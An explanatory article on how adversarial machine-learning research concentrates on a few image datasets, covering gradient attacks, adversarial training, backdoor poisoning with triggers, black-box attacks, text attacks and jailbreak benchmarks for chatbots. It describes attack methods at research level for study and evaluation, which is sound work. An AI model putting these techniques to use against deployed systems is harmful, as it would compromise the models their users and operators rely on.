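# Dataset concentration in adversarial machine learning: the dominance of image benchmarks and what it leaves untested

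## Adversarial attacks and the datasets they are tested on

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make a machine-learning model err, by altering its inputs or training data, and how to prevent this. Some of the earliest work, in 2004, showed that small changes to an email could get spam past a simple statistical filter. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks with similarly small changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, traces this history and counts more than 11,000 references on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) reports that attacks on image classifiers are the most common kind in the literature. Researchers run most of these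 attacks on the same few public image datasets.

### The attacker's problem

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change of 0.007 to each pixel value, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

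To find such an input, the attacker turns the training procedure around. Training uses a loss, a number L that is high when the model's output is far from the correct label y, and lowers it by adjusting the model's parameters θ. The attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image x:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, meaning the changes to the pixels, and ‖δ‖ is its size. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed, and x + δ must also be a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance.

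Without a budget, the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon, and the model would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore try to set ε low enough that no allowed change alters an image's true label. On that assumption, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for large networks, so in practice robust accuracy means the share still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. Every published figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Papers on attacks more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its goal.

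### Measuring the size of a change

The image literature mostly uses two distances, L-infinity and L2, to measure how much an attacker changes an image. Suppose an attacker changes a three-pixel image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76), on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The differences are 0.03, 0 and −0.04. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference regardless of sign, which is 0.04. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

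Robust accuracy under an L-infinity limit is by itself weak evidence of robust accuracy under an L2 limit, and vice versa, because the two limits allow different changes. L-infinity allows an attacker to change every pixel at once, but each only slightly, whereas L2 also allows a large change to a few pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255, the usual L-infinity limit for such images, produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit of 0.5. But that L2 limit allows a single number to change by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the L-infinity limit allows.

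### From one gradient step to many

The simplest attack needs one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Suppose that for the three-pixel image it is (2.0, −0.5, 0.1) and that ε is 0.03. FGSM keeps only the signs (+, −, +) and moves each pixel by the full 0.03 in the direction of its sign, which gives (0.53, 0.17, 0.83). If the loss were linear, it would rise by 0.03 × (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.078, and no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more. The third pixel hardly affects the loss, but it moves as far as the first because the L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately.

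Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why such small changes work. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the limit on the change to each pixel stays fixed. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the explanation to hold.

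Since the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The attack starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there and takes a step of size α. The projection Proj then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and the attack repeats from the new point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on the digit images of MNIST. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it used 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can change direction along the way.

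They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial training and how researchers test defences

If an attack is a maximisation, a defence can be a minimisation wrapped around it. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as

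minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD on every image against the current model, then updates θ to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used to generate the training examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks against FGSM with large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle only that narrow kind of perturbation and showed no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD worked better.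 Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and their MNIST network reached 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

Many other defences looked as good or better when first published. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, now the common first test. It combines four attacks with fixed settings: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and an attack that uses only the model's output scores. The model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Researchers also run adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, because a defence can disable a standard attack, for example by making the gradient useless, without removing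 the adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein, who presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, ran it on 49 models without a random component. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the researchers who proposed the defences had already tried some adaptive attack on nearly all of them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

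### Types of attack and levels of access

The attacks discussed so far are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to an already trained model. Poisoning attacks come earlier and alter the training data or the model itself. They may degrade the model in general or cause errors on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model err only when a chosen trigger is present. For instance, the attacker might add a small coloured square to some training images and mislabel them, so that the trained model works normally unless the square appears. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors differ from other attacks in requiring control of both training and test data. They date the first poisoning attacks to work on computer worms in 2006 and spam in 2008, and report that the first backdoor poisoning attacks came from experiments on images.

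Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, as FGSM and PGD require. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may be a score for each class or just the final label. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each color value of each pixel and comparing the results. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 image, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

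In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on their own model and uses it on the target, which avoids most queries to the target. The attack is usually weaker than a white-box attack, by an amount that depends on how similar the two models are. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under a direct seven-step PGD attack and 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy. Examples from a copy given only ordinary training barely affected the network, and its accuracy stayed at 86.0%.

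### The four image datasets

*Adversarial Examples*, an early survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), named MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as the three most widely used datasets for evaluating attacks on image classifiers. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with finer categories than CIFAR-10, often appears alongside them.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size in pixels | Classes | Number of images | Usual L-infinity budget |
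| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 0.3 (about 76 of 255 brightness levels) |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs, wider range of objects | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 8/255 |
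| ImageNet (1,000-class version) | Colour photographs from the web | Varies; models often take 224 × 224 | 1,000 | About 1.28 million training, 50,000 validation | 4/255 |

The budgets are those Croce and Hein used. Croce and colleagues set the same values for the CIFAR sets and ImageNet in their ranking, which does not include MNIST. The usual L2 budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 3 is common on ImageNet. "ImageNet" also refers to the full collection of 14,197,122 images from which the 1,000-class version comes, and surveys sometimes confuse the two.

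MNIST's perturbation budget is far larger than the others because each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink", as Goodfellow and colleagues put it, and people can still read a digit after its grey levels have shifted a good deal. But Mądry and colleagues noted that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Because the budgets differ, the gap between a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST and one of 46% on CIFAR-10 doesn't simply reflect a difference in difficulty between the datasets.

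The size of a dataset affects how thoroughly researchers test on it. Croce and Hein used the whole test set for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 1,000 validation images for ImageNet. According to Yuan and colleagues, most attack papers likewise used only part of ImageNet.

### Two questions about the evidence

How concentrated is the evidence on these few datasets, and has that changed as language models have spread? Do the findings hold for other images, other types of data and systems that people use?

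The attacker's problem as stated above gives reasons for doubt because it treats the input as a list of numbers that an attacker can change freely by small amounts, and assumes that a short distance means an unimportant change. Vassilev and colleagues observe that text comes in discrete units and has to keep its meaning, and that altered network traffic or program files must follow the rules of their format. Two studies they cite found that attacks designed for continuous data produced infeasible examples when applied to such inputs.

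A finding that carries over is easy to confuse with a transfer attack, described earlier. A transfer attack uses an input altered to fool one model against another model, often one that shares the same dataset. A finding carries over when a separate experiment, on a second dataset or in a second domain, gives the same result. Adversarial examples made on one CIFAR-10 network may fool ten others, but that would not show whether adversarial training protects a malware detector.

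## Counts of papers by type of data and by dataset

*The Road to Secure and Trusted AI* (2021), from Adversa AI, an Israeli company that does research and consulting on AI security, covers 1,932 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2010 to 2019 and gives the share for each type of data under attack. The company's researchers took the papers from arXiv, a public repository whose papers need not be peer reviewed, and used other sources only to cross-check and fill in details. They counted only papers that dealt with a malicious attacker, which excluded those that use adversarial examples to explain how a model works or adversarial training to make a model more reliable in general.

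### Types of data from 2010 to 2019

Images made up 60.8% of the attacked data, about six times the share of text, the next largest type.

| Type of data | Share | Papers, if the share applies to all 1,932 | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 60.8% | 1,175 | 0.3697 |
| Text | 10.0% | 193 | 0.0100 |
| Record | 5.5% | 106 | 0.0030 |
| Binary | 4.3% | 83 | 0.0018 |
| Audio | 4.1% | 79 | 0.0017 |
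| Graph | 3.2% | 62 | 0.0010 |
| Signal | 3.0% | 58 | 0.0009 |
| Agent | 2.8% | 54 | 0.0008 |
| 3D | 2.2% | 43 | 0.0005 |
| Traffic | 2.1% | 41 | 0.0004 |
| Video | 1.9% | 37 | 0.0004 |

Adversa AI did not define these categories. "Record" presumably means rows of a table, such as loan applications, and "binary" means program files. "Signal" probably covers sensor and radio readings, and "agent" probably means a system that learns to act by trial and error, for instance in a game.

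The paper counts in the table are rough because the company did not say whether the shares refer to all 1,932 papers or only to the attacks in them. It also did not explain how it counted a paper that uses two types of data. The shares add up to 99.9%, so it must have either assigned each paper to one type or rescaled the totals.

The company's list of "Attacked AI datasets" names no datasets, so it can't be used to distinguish MNIST from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Its list of attacked applications is slightly more informative. Image classification, the task for which researchers use all three datasets, accounts for 43.4% of that list. Other uses of images have much smaller shares, with face recognition at 6.7%, object detection at 2.7% and medical imaging at 1.9%. Malware detection accounts for 4.3% and speech recognition for 3.0%.

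Although the company's data covers a decade, about 84% of the papers date from 2018 and 2019. The company found between 2 and 5 papers a year from 2010 to 2014, 20 in 2015, and then 56, 218, 617 and 1,002 in the four years to 2019. The six years up to 2015 contribute only 39 papers, or 2% of the sample, so even if researchers in those years had worked only on malware, the overall shares would hardly reflect it. The sample excludes the early attacks on spam filters and worm detectors, which came before 2010. It also excludes nearly all work since 2019. NIST's count for 2021 to mid-2024 is over five times the size of this sample, although NIST may have counted more broadly.

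Adversa AI earns money from concern about AI security, and its report calls the industry "terrifyingly unprepared". That interest probably affects its warnings more than its split between images and audio, but it published no coding sheet, so nobody can check how it classified a particular paper. The report also relies on preprints, which may distort the shares. If researchers on malware or network traffic post fewer preprints than researchers on images, the image share is too high. The company expected that it had undercounted research from China. It also excluded papers on general robustness, and if those mostly use images too, the image share for the wider field is higher than 60.8%. The sizes of these errors are unknown.

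### The shares as a single number

The eleven shares can be condensed into one measure of concentration, which ecologists use for species and economists for market shares:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₁²)

Here each p is the share of one type of data, written as a fraction. If all eleven types had equal shares, the sum would be 11 × (1/11)² = 1/11, and N would be 11. If one type had everything, N would be 1. The squared shares in the table add up to about 0.390, so N is about 2.6, which means the sample is as concentrated as one split equally among 2.6 types. The sum is also the probability that two items drawn at random from the sample concern the same type of data. It is 39% here, compared with 9% for equal shares.

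Images alone contribute 0.370 of the 0.390, so they account for almost all of the concentration. Without them, and with the other ten shares scaled up to total 100%, N is 7.4 out of a possible 10, which means the rest of the field is spread fairly evenly. Mistakes in classifying the small categories therefore barely change N, but mistakes about images have a larger effect. If the true image share were five percentage points lower, N would be about 3.0, and if it were five points higher, about 2.2.

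The result also depends on how finely one divides the field. Adversa AI grouped the same research into four areas: vision (65%), analytics (18%), language (13%) and autonomy (4%). This gives an N of 2.1 out of a possible 4. The company listed only the ten largest of the about 58 applications separately, but N for the applications is just under 5 regardless of how the remaining 24.1% is divided among the others. Values of N from two surveys are comparable only if both use the same categories.

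### Datasets in research on backdoor defences

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) made a later and more selective count of named datasets in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, a review of 183 papers that propose defences against backdoor attacks. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review common in security research.) They searched four leading security conferences and five leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2025, and added two widely used defences from other venues. They went through every paper by hand and recorded the datasets used in its experiments, the type of data in each dataset, the models, the attacks and the assumptions about the attacker.

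Over 73% of the backdoor defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while ImageNet appeared in about 20% of papers. Abad and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 as the baseline for most evaluations, so if "most" means more than half, between half and about three quarters of the papers used it. Yuan and colleagues had already written in 2017 that MNIST and CIFAR-10 were easy to attack and defend because they are simple and small, and that ImageNet was the best dataset available for evaluating attacks. Judging by this sample, researchers working on backdoor defences mostly did not follow that advice.

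Abad and colleagues describe the 73% figure in two ways. In their introduction it is the share of defences evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and in their conclusion it is the share evaluated *only* on these. The second version conflicts with their finding that defences most often use three datasets. A paper that uses only MNIST or CIFAR-10 has at most two. If 73% of papers were like that, at most 27% could use three datasets, and either one or two would be more common than three. So the 73% must be the share of papers that use at least one of the two datasets, possibly with others.

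The same papers also rely on a narrow set of models and attacks. Most test their defence on networks from a single family, ResNet. The two most common test attacks, BadNets and Blended, both date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Adding a third small image dataset does little to broaden a defence paper's evidence if the paper keeps the same network and the same old attacks. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend more varied datasets, models and attacks rather than simply more of them.

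### Has the balance between images and text changed?

Abad and colleagues report that images remained the most common type of data throughout, that text received more attention from 2022, and that the types of data have become more varied in recent years. They suggest that the rise of large language models may be a reason. They don't give yearly percentages for each type of data, but they do give the total number of papers per year. The nine conferences published 1 backdoor defence in 2018, 3 in 2019, 3 in 2020, 15 in 2021, 24 in 2022, 51 in 2023 and 48 in 2024, with 36 in the incomplete count for 2025. Only 22 of these papers came out before 2022, compared with 159 since, so a handful more or fewer text papers in the early years would considerably change text's share before 2022. There is therefore much stronger evidence that images have kept their lead since 2022 than there is for the size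 of the shift towards text.

Few of the defences apply to more than one type of data. Abad and colleagues list 140 defences that work on a single type and 20 that work on several, which makes 12.5% of the 160 defences in that comparison. What a defence inspects seems to matter. Some defences examine the inputs, for example by looking for a trigger in an image. Others examine the values that the network computes from an input, and others the parameters of the network itself. From the percentages they report, one can work out how often each kind covers several types of data:

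| What the defence inspects | Defences for one type of data | Defences for several types | Share covering several |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| Values inside the network | 33 | 3 | 8% |
| Parameters | 62 | 14 | 18% |

The rows add up to more than 160 because some defences inspect more than one thing. Defences that inspect a network's parameters are more often used on several types of data, perhaps because a network has parameters whether it processes images or text. But only 20 defences in total are used on several types, so the percentages are rough. Some of the other 140 may work on other types of data but never have been tried on them. The low share of general defences is also partly a choice. Abad and colleagues write that more general defences can be less effective, and that companies often get more reliable results from a defence built for one application.

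### Counts from security conferences and narrower surveys

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined all 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and classed 88 of them (5.7%) as adversarial machine learning. Of those 88, 78 considered only deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, although deployed detection systems often combine such networks with simpler methods. This concentration by type of model could persist even if researchers tested on a wider range of data.

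Apruzzese and colleagues also recorded which types of data each paper used (images, audio, text or other). These categories are enough to measure the dominance of images, but program files, network traffic, graphs and tables all fall under "other", and these are among the areas where a count would be most useful. Apruzzese and colleagues' selection is easier to check than Adversa AI's because they published a list of the papers on machine learning and security that they excluded as out of scope.

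Narrower surveys indicate which datasets researchers use. *Literature Characterization*, the online companion to a survey of how training data affects adversarial robustness, lists abbreviations for the 21 datasets in the surveyed experiments. Seventeen are image datasets. The other four are two text datasets (Wikipedia-31K and AmazonCat-13K), a table of shellfish measurements (Abalone) and a set of artificial points forming two half-moons. The list includes no speech, malware, network traffic or graph datasets.

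Several of the seventeen image datasets are also closely related. One consists of just the ones and sevens from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST copies MNIST's format with pictures of clothing, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The rest show some variety, including street scenes, faces, photographs of materials, chest X-rays, and images of skin and the retina. Because a dataset used in one experiment counts as much in the list as one used in fifty, 17 out of 21 is a poor estimate of the share of papers that use images. The list is better evidence of what is missing, since it omits whole types of data even though the survey is specifically about how data affects robustness.

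In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) collected 164 black-box attacks from 2014 to 2023, of which 102 appeared at major conferences. They searched 13 security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences for words such as "transfer" and "query", then followed the citations to and from the papers they found. All 164 attacks are on image classifiers because Suya and colleagues restricted their review to these, explaining that they are the most widely studied domain. Abad and colleagues likewise limited their own experiments to images, citing the percentage of papers that do so, and both papers thus added to the existing imbalance.

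This makes such reviews easy to misuse as evidence that images dominate the field. All 164 attacks concern images because the selection rule excluded any that did not.

### Why the counts differ

The counts of Adversa AI and of Abad and colleagues cannot establish whether research became more concentrated on images over time, because the two samples differ in too many ways. The share of images was 60.8% in the older sample. In the newer one, at least 73% of papers use images, and counting papers that use only image datasets other than MNIST and CIFAR-10 would raise that figure.

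The samples from Adversa AI and from Abad and colleagues cover different attacks. In Adversa AI's sample, 81.0% of the attacks are evasion attacks, 2.3% are backdoor attacks, and 1.2% are "trojans", which the company defines as hidden behaviour planted by tampering with the model. The sample of Abad and colleagues contains only defences against backdoors, a line of work that began with images. Their totals include just six papers from the four security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning as a whole at the same conferences in those years. Findings about backdoor defences could therefore be quite untypical of the field.

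The places of publication also differ. Of the 181 papers that Abad and colleagues found at their nine conferences, 133 came from AI conferences and 48 from security conferences. Eighteen came from CVPR, a computer vision conference where papers on speech or malware would not fit. Including CVPR is reasonable because much of the work on backdoors appears there, but it raises the share of image papers. A review that covered speech-processing conferences instead would get a different result.

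The counting rules matter less here. A paper that tests on both CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews counts in full towards the 73%, whereas Adversa AI's shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for text means a smaller one for images. This can explain only a modest part of the difference, because relatively few of the backdoor defences cover more than one type of data. However, N can't be calculated from the shares of individual datasets, because a typical paper uses three, and the shares of MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the rest therefore add up to well over 100%.

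Three quarters of the papers at the nine conferences appeared in 2023 or later, when text was already receiving more attention. All else being equal, the share using images should therefore be lower than in 2018 and 2019. It is higher, more likely because of the choice of attack and venue than because of the dates. Measuring whether the share has fallen across adversarial machine learning as a whole would require applying one selection rule and one set of categories to every year.

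### Small shares and neglect

Adversarial machine learning may concentrate on images simply because machine learning as a whole did. We can't tell from the counts above, because they don't include the share of all neural network research in 2018 and 2019 that used images. If that share were, hypothetically, 60%, then an image share of 60.8% in adversarial research would be about what one would expect. If it were only 30%, attacks on images would be over-represented by a factor of two.

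A domain's share of papers can also be compared with how widely machine learning is used there and with how much harm attacks could do, and the two comparisons can disagree. Network traffic made up 2.1% of the attacked data in Adversa AI's count. Whether this is too little depends on how many organisations rely on machine learning to inspect their traffic, how much damage an undetected attack does, and whether attackers would craft adversarial examples when something easier works. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why people who run such systems have given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. If they are right, a domain with few papers on such attacks may still be getting about as much attention as its users need.

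Adversa AI warned that applications with fewer published attacks might be at greater risk because fewer people develop defences for them. This is plausible, and it would explain how a domain could look safe merely because nobody had tested it. The company found that attack papers (49.0%) and defence papers (47.2%) were about equally common overall, but it did not break this down by type of data, so one cannot tell whether audio, for example, has fewer defences for each known attack than images have.

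Percentages also don't show how much work has been done. If Adversa AI's percentages apply to all its papers, the 4.1% for audio is about 79 papers, which is enough to establish the main attacks on speech recognition if the experiments are good. More than a thousand papers on images may add less than expected, since many repeat similar experiments on the same data.

Coverage can be uneven even within images, the best-studied domain. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks on images by what the attacker can learn from the target model and what data the attacker holds. The attacker either cannot query the model or can see only the predicted label, the scores for the top few classes, or all the scores. The attacker's data may overlap with the model's training data fully, partly or not at all, and may or may not be enough to train a useful model. Of the 24 resulting combinations, 12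 contain no attacks. Only one attack was designed for a model that returns scores for just the top few classes, although many commercial image services work that way.

None of the attacks assumes an attacker who has plenty of images that differ from the target's training data. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, such as when someone uses ImageNet to attack a medical image classifier. Researchers can easily miss this case when they experiment on a single public dataset, because training both the target and the attacker's own model on CIFAR-10 gives the attacker data that matches the target's.

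## The growth of text and its own standard datasets

Text made up 10.0% of the attacked data in Adversa AI's sample, which ends in 2019, and researchers working on backdoor defences have paid more attention to text since 2022. Tracking text's share from year to year would require choosing papers by one rule and labelling each by data type. No such series seems to exist, but several partial counts narrow down how the share could have changed.

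### Counts of text papers since 2019

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, kept a well-known list of papers on adversarial examples, which Carlini (2018) describes as unfiltered. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from August 2019, put the total at over 1,000 papers, with more than one new paper a day (Carlini, 2019). According to *New pages*, an announcement by the Waseda University group that now continues the list, it had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. The total had grown by an average of nearly six papers a day since the 2019 talk. The Waseda group added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about eight a day.

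The two lists don't label papers by data type, and neither does a similar one by Lorenz (2024), so the totals don't show whether the growth came from text or images.

Labels alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the Waseda group selects papers with a statistical filter trained on Carlini's entries. The filter scores each new paper on its wording, and the group lists those that score at least 40%. Only two of the thirty highest-scoring titles from August 2026 are plainly about text or language models alone, compared with about ten of the 25 titles with scores in the 60s. Papers on language models seem to score lower because their wording differs from that of older work on images, so a different cut-off would change text's share of the list.

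*FRAME* (2025), a method for estimating the risk of attacks on a given system, comes with a collection of published attacks sorted by field. Its developers searched selected conferences and journals from 2010 onward and extracted the details with a language model, whose average accuracy was 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%, leaving at most 23% for language, speech and everything else. From 2017 to 2021, as vision research grew, there were ten times as many papers on vision as on language. In Adversa AI's sample, the ratio was about six to one. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey of more than 400 papers, reports that most work on attacks and defences still used vision models, even at general machine-learning conferences.

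Machine learning as a whole was less focused on images. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104,482 papers from 22 conferences. Its papers from 2021 include 3,272 from computer vision conferences and 4,138 from conferences on language and speech. Adversarial research therefore favoured images far more than the relative sizes of the two fields would explain. The comparison is incomplete because general machine-learning conferences contributed another 4,703 papers that year, many of which may have used images.

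After 2022 the numbers for language models become very large and hard to interpret. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, report nearly 50,000 papers on language-model safety within two years of ChatGPT's launch, more than three times the length of Carlini's whole list. That figure is probably generous. When they searched the same database for papers on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model makes up, they got about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned the subject only as background. From four curated lists they kept just 382 papers on hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection, apart from benchmarks. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page.)

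Text's share also depends on the counting rule. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 267 of 272 security papers that use language models (98.2%) involve text. But a typical paper involves two types of data, so text makes up only 46% of the 582 data-type entries recorded across all the papers.

The spread of language models has also created new work on images, as many models now accept pictures and sound. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies, of which 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. A paper in which an altered photograph misleads a chatbot could count as work on images, text or both.

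The number of papers on text has clearly grown since 2022, and text's share is very probably higher than it was in 2019. The counts don't show by how much, or whether text has overtaken images.

### From pixels to words

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Adding 1 to a pixel value makes the pixel slightly brighter, but adding 1 to a token's number produces an unrelated token. The model converts each token into a list of continuous values, so an attacker can compute a gradient, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that doesn't match any token. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) name this in *Position* as one reason gradient-based attacks work less well on text.

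There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. A limit of one changed word would allow an attacker to remove "not" from "the film was not good", which reverses the meaning, so a classifier should change its answer. The same limit would exclude "I didn't enjoy the movie", which shares only one word with the original sentence but expresses the same opinion.

Early attacks on text classifiers replaced the perturbation budget with a series of checks. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), first removes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's score drops. It then replaces the most influential words with synonyms, keeping a replacement only if it is the same part of speech and a separate neural network rates the new sentence as close enough in meaning. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is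 a software library that divides such attacks into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search procedure, so researchers can swap one part and measure the effect.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris and colleagues asked people to judge the altered texts from TextFooler and a similar attack. Many of the texts had lost their original meaning, and far fewer attacks succeeded once the researchers tightened the constraints on how a text could be altered.

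This work had its own small group of standard datasets. TextFooler's tests used film reviews (IMDB and MR), business reviews (Yelp), news stories sorted into four topics (AG News), a set of real and fake news articles, and two sets of sentence pairs. Each text has one correct label, as each image in CIFAR-10 does, so robust accuracy means much the same as it does for images.

### Three sets of harmful requests

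A chatbot's answer has no single correct label, so researchers who test chatbots against jailbreaks use a list of requests that a model should refuse. They report the attack success rate, here the share of those requests that get a harmful answer. Three lists are especially prominent. According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), AdvBench first appeared with GCG, an automated attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, and other researchers then adopted the list. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench, intended as a standard comparison of attacks and defences, and Chao and colleagues published JailbreakBench. Croce and Andriushchenko, who had helped build the RobustBench ranking for images, also worked on JailbreakBench.

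| Dataset | Harmful requests | Margin of error at a 50% success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 520 | ±4.3 percentage points |
| HarmBench | 400 text-only (510 including those with images) | ±4.9 points for the 400 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | ±9.8 points |

The margins follow from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of requests. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the formula gives ±1.0 percentage points. If attacks get past one defence on 40 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests and past another on 50, the order could easily reverse with another hundred requests of the same kind. There seems to be no published measurement of how often rankings of defences change between these three datasets.

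The formula assumes that the requests are independent, but AdvBench's are not entirely so. It contains several requests for the same thing in slightly different words, such as instructions for making a bomb. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the others, so the real margin is wider than 4.3 points. Applying several attacks to the same requests doesn't reduce the uncertainty much. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) combines six jailbreak methods with AdvBench to produce 3,120 test inputs, for which the formula would give ±1.8 points. That margin would be misleading for conclusions about harmful requests in general, because the inputs still cover only 520 requests. The same experiments also use 300 requests from HarmBench.

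*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) calls AdvBench the most widely used dataset of malicious instructions, but gives no count. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) found mentions of GCG in 376 of 932 papers on attacks against language models, or 40%, which is a rough indication of AdvBench's use. Some of those papers only cite GCG, and others may have run it on different requests, so AdvBench's share could be higher or lower. The 40% isn't comparable with the 73% of backdoor defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

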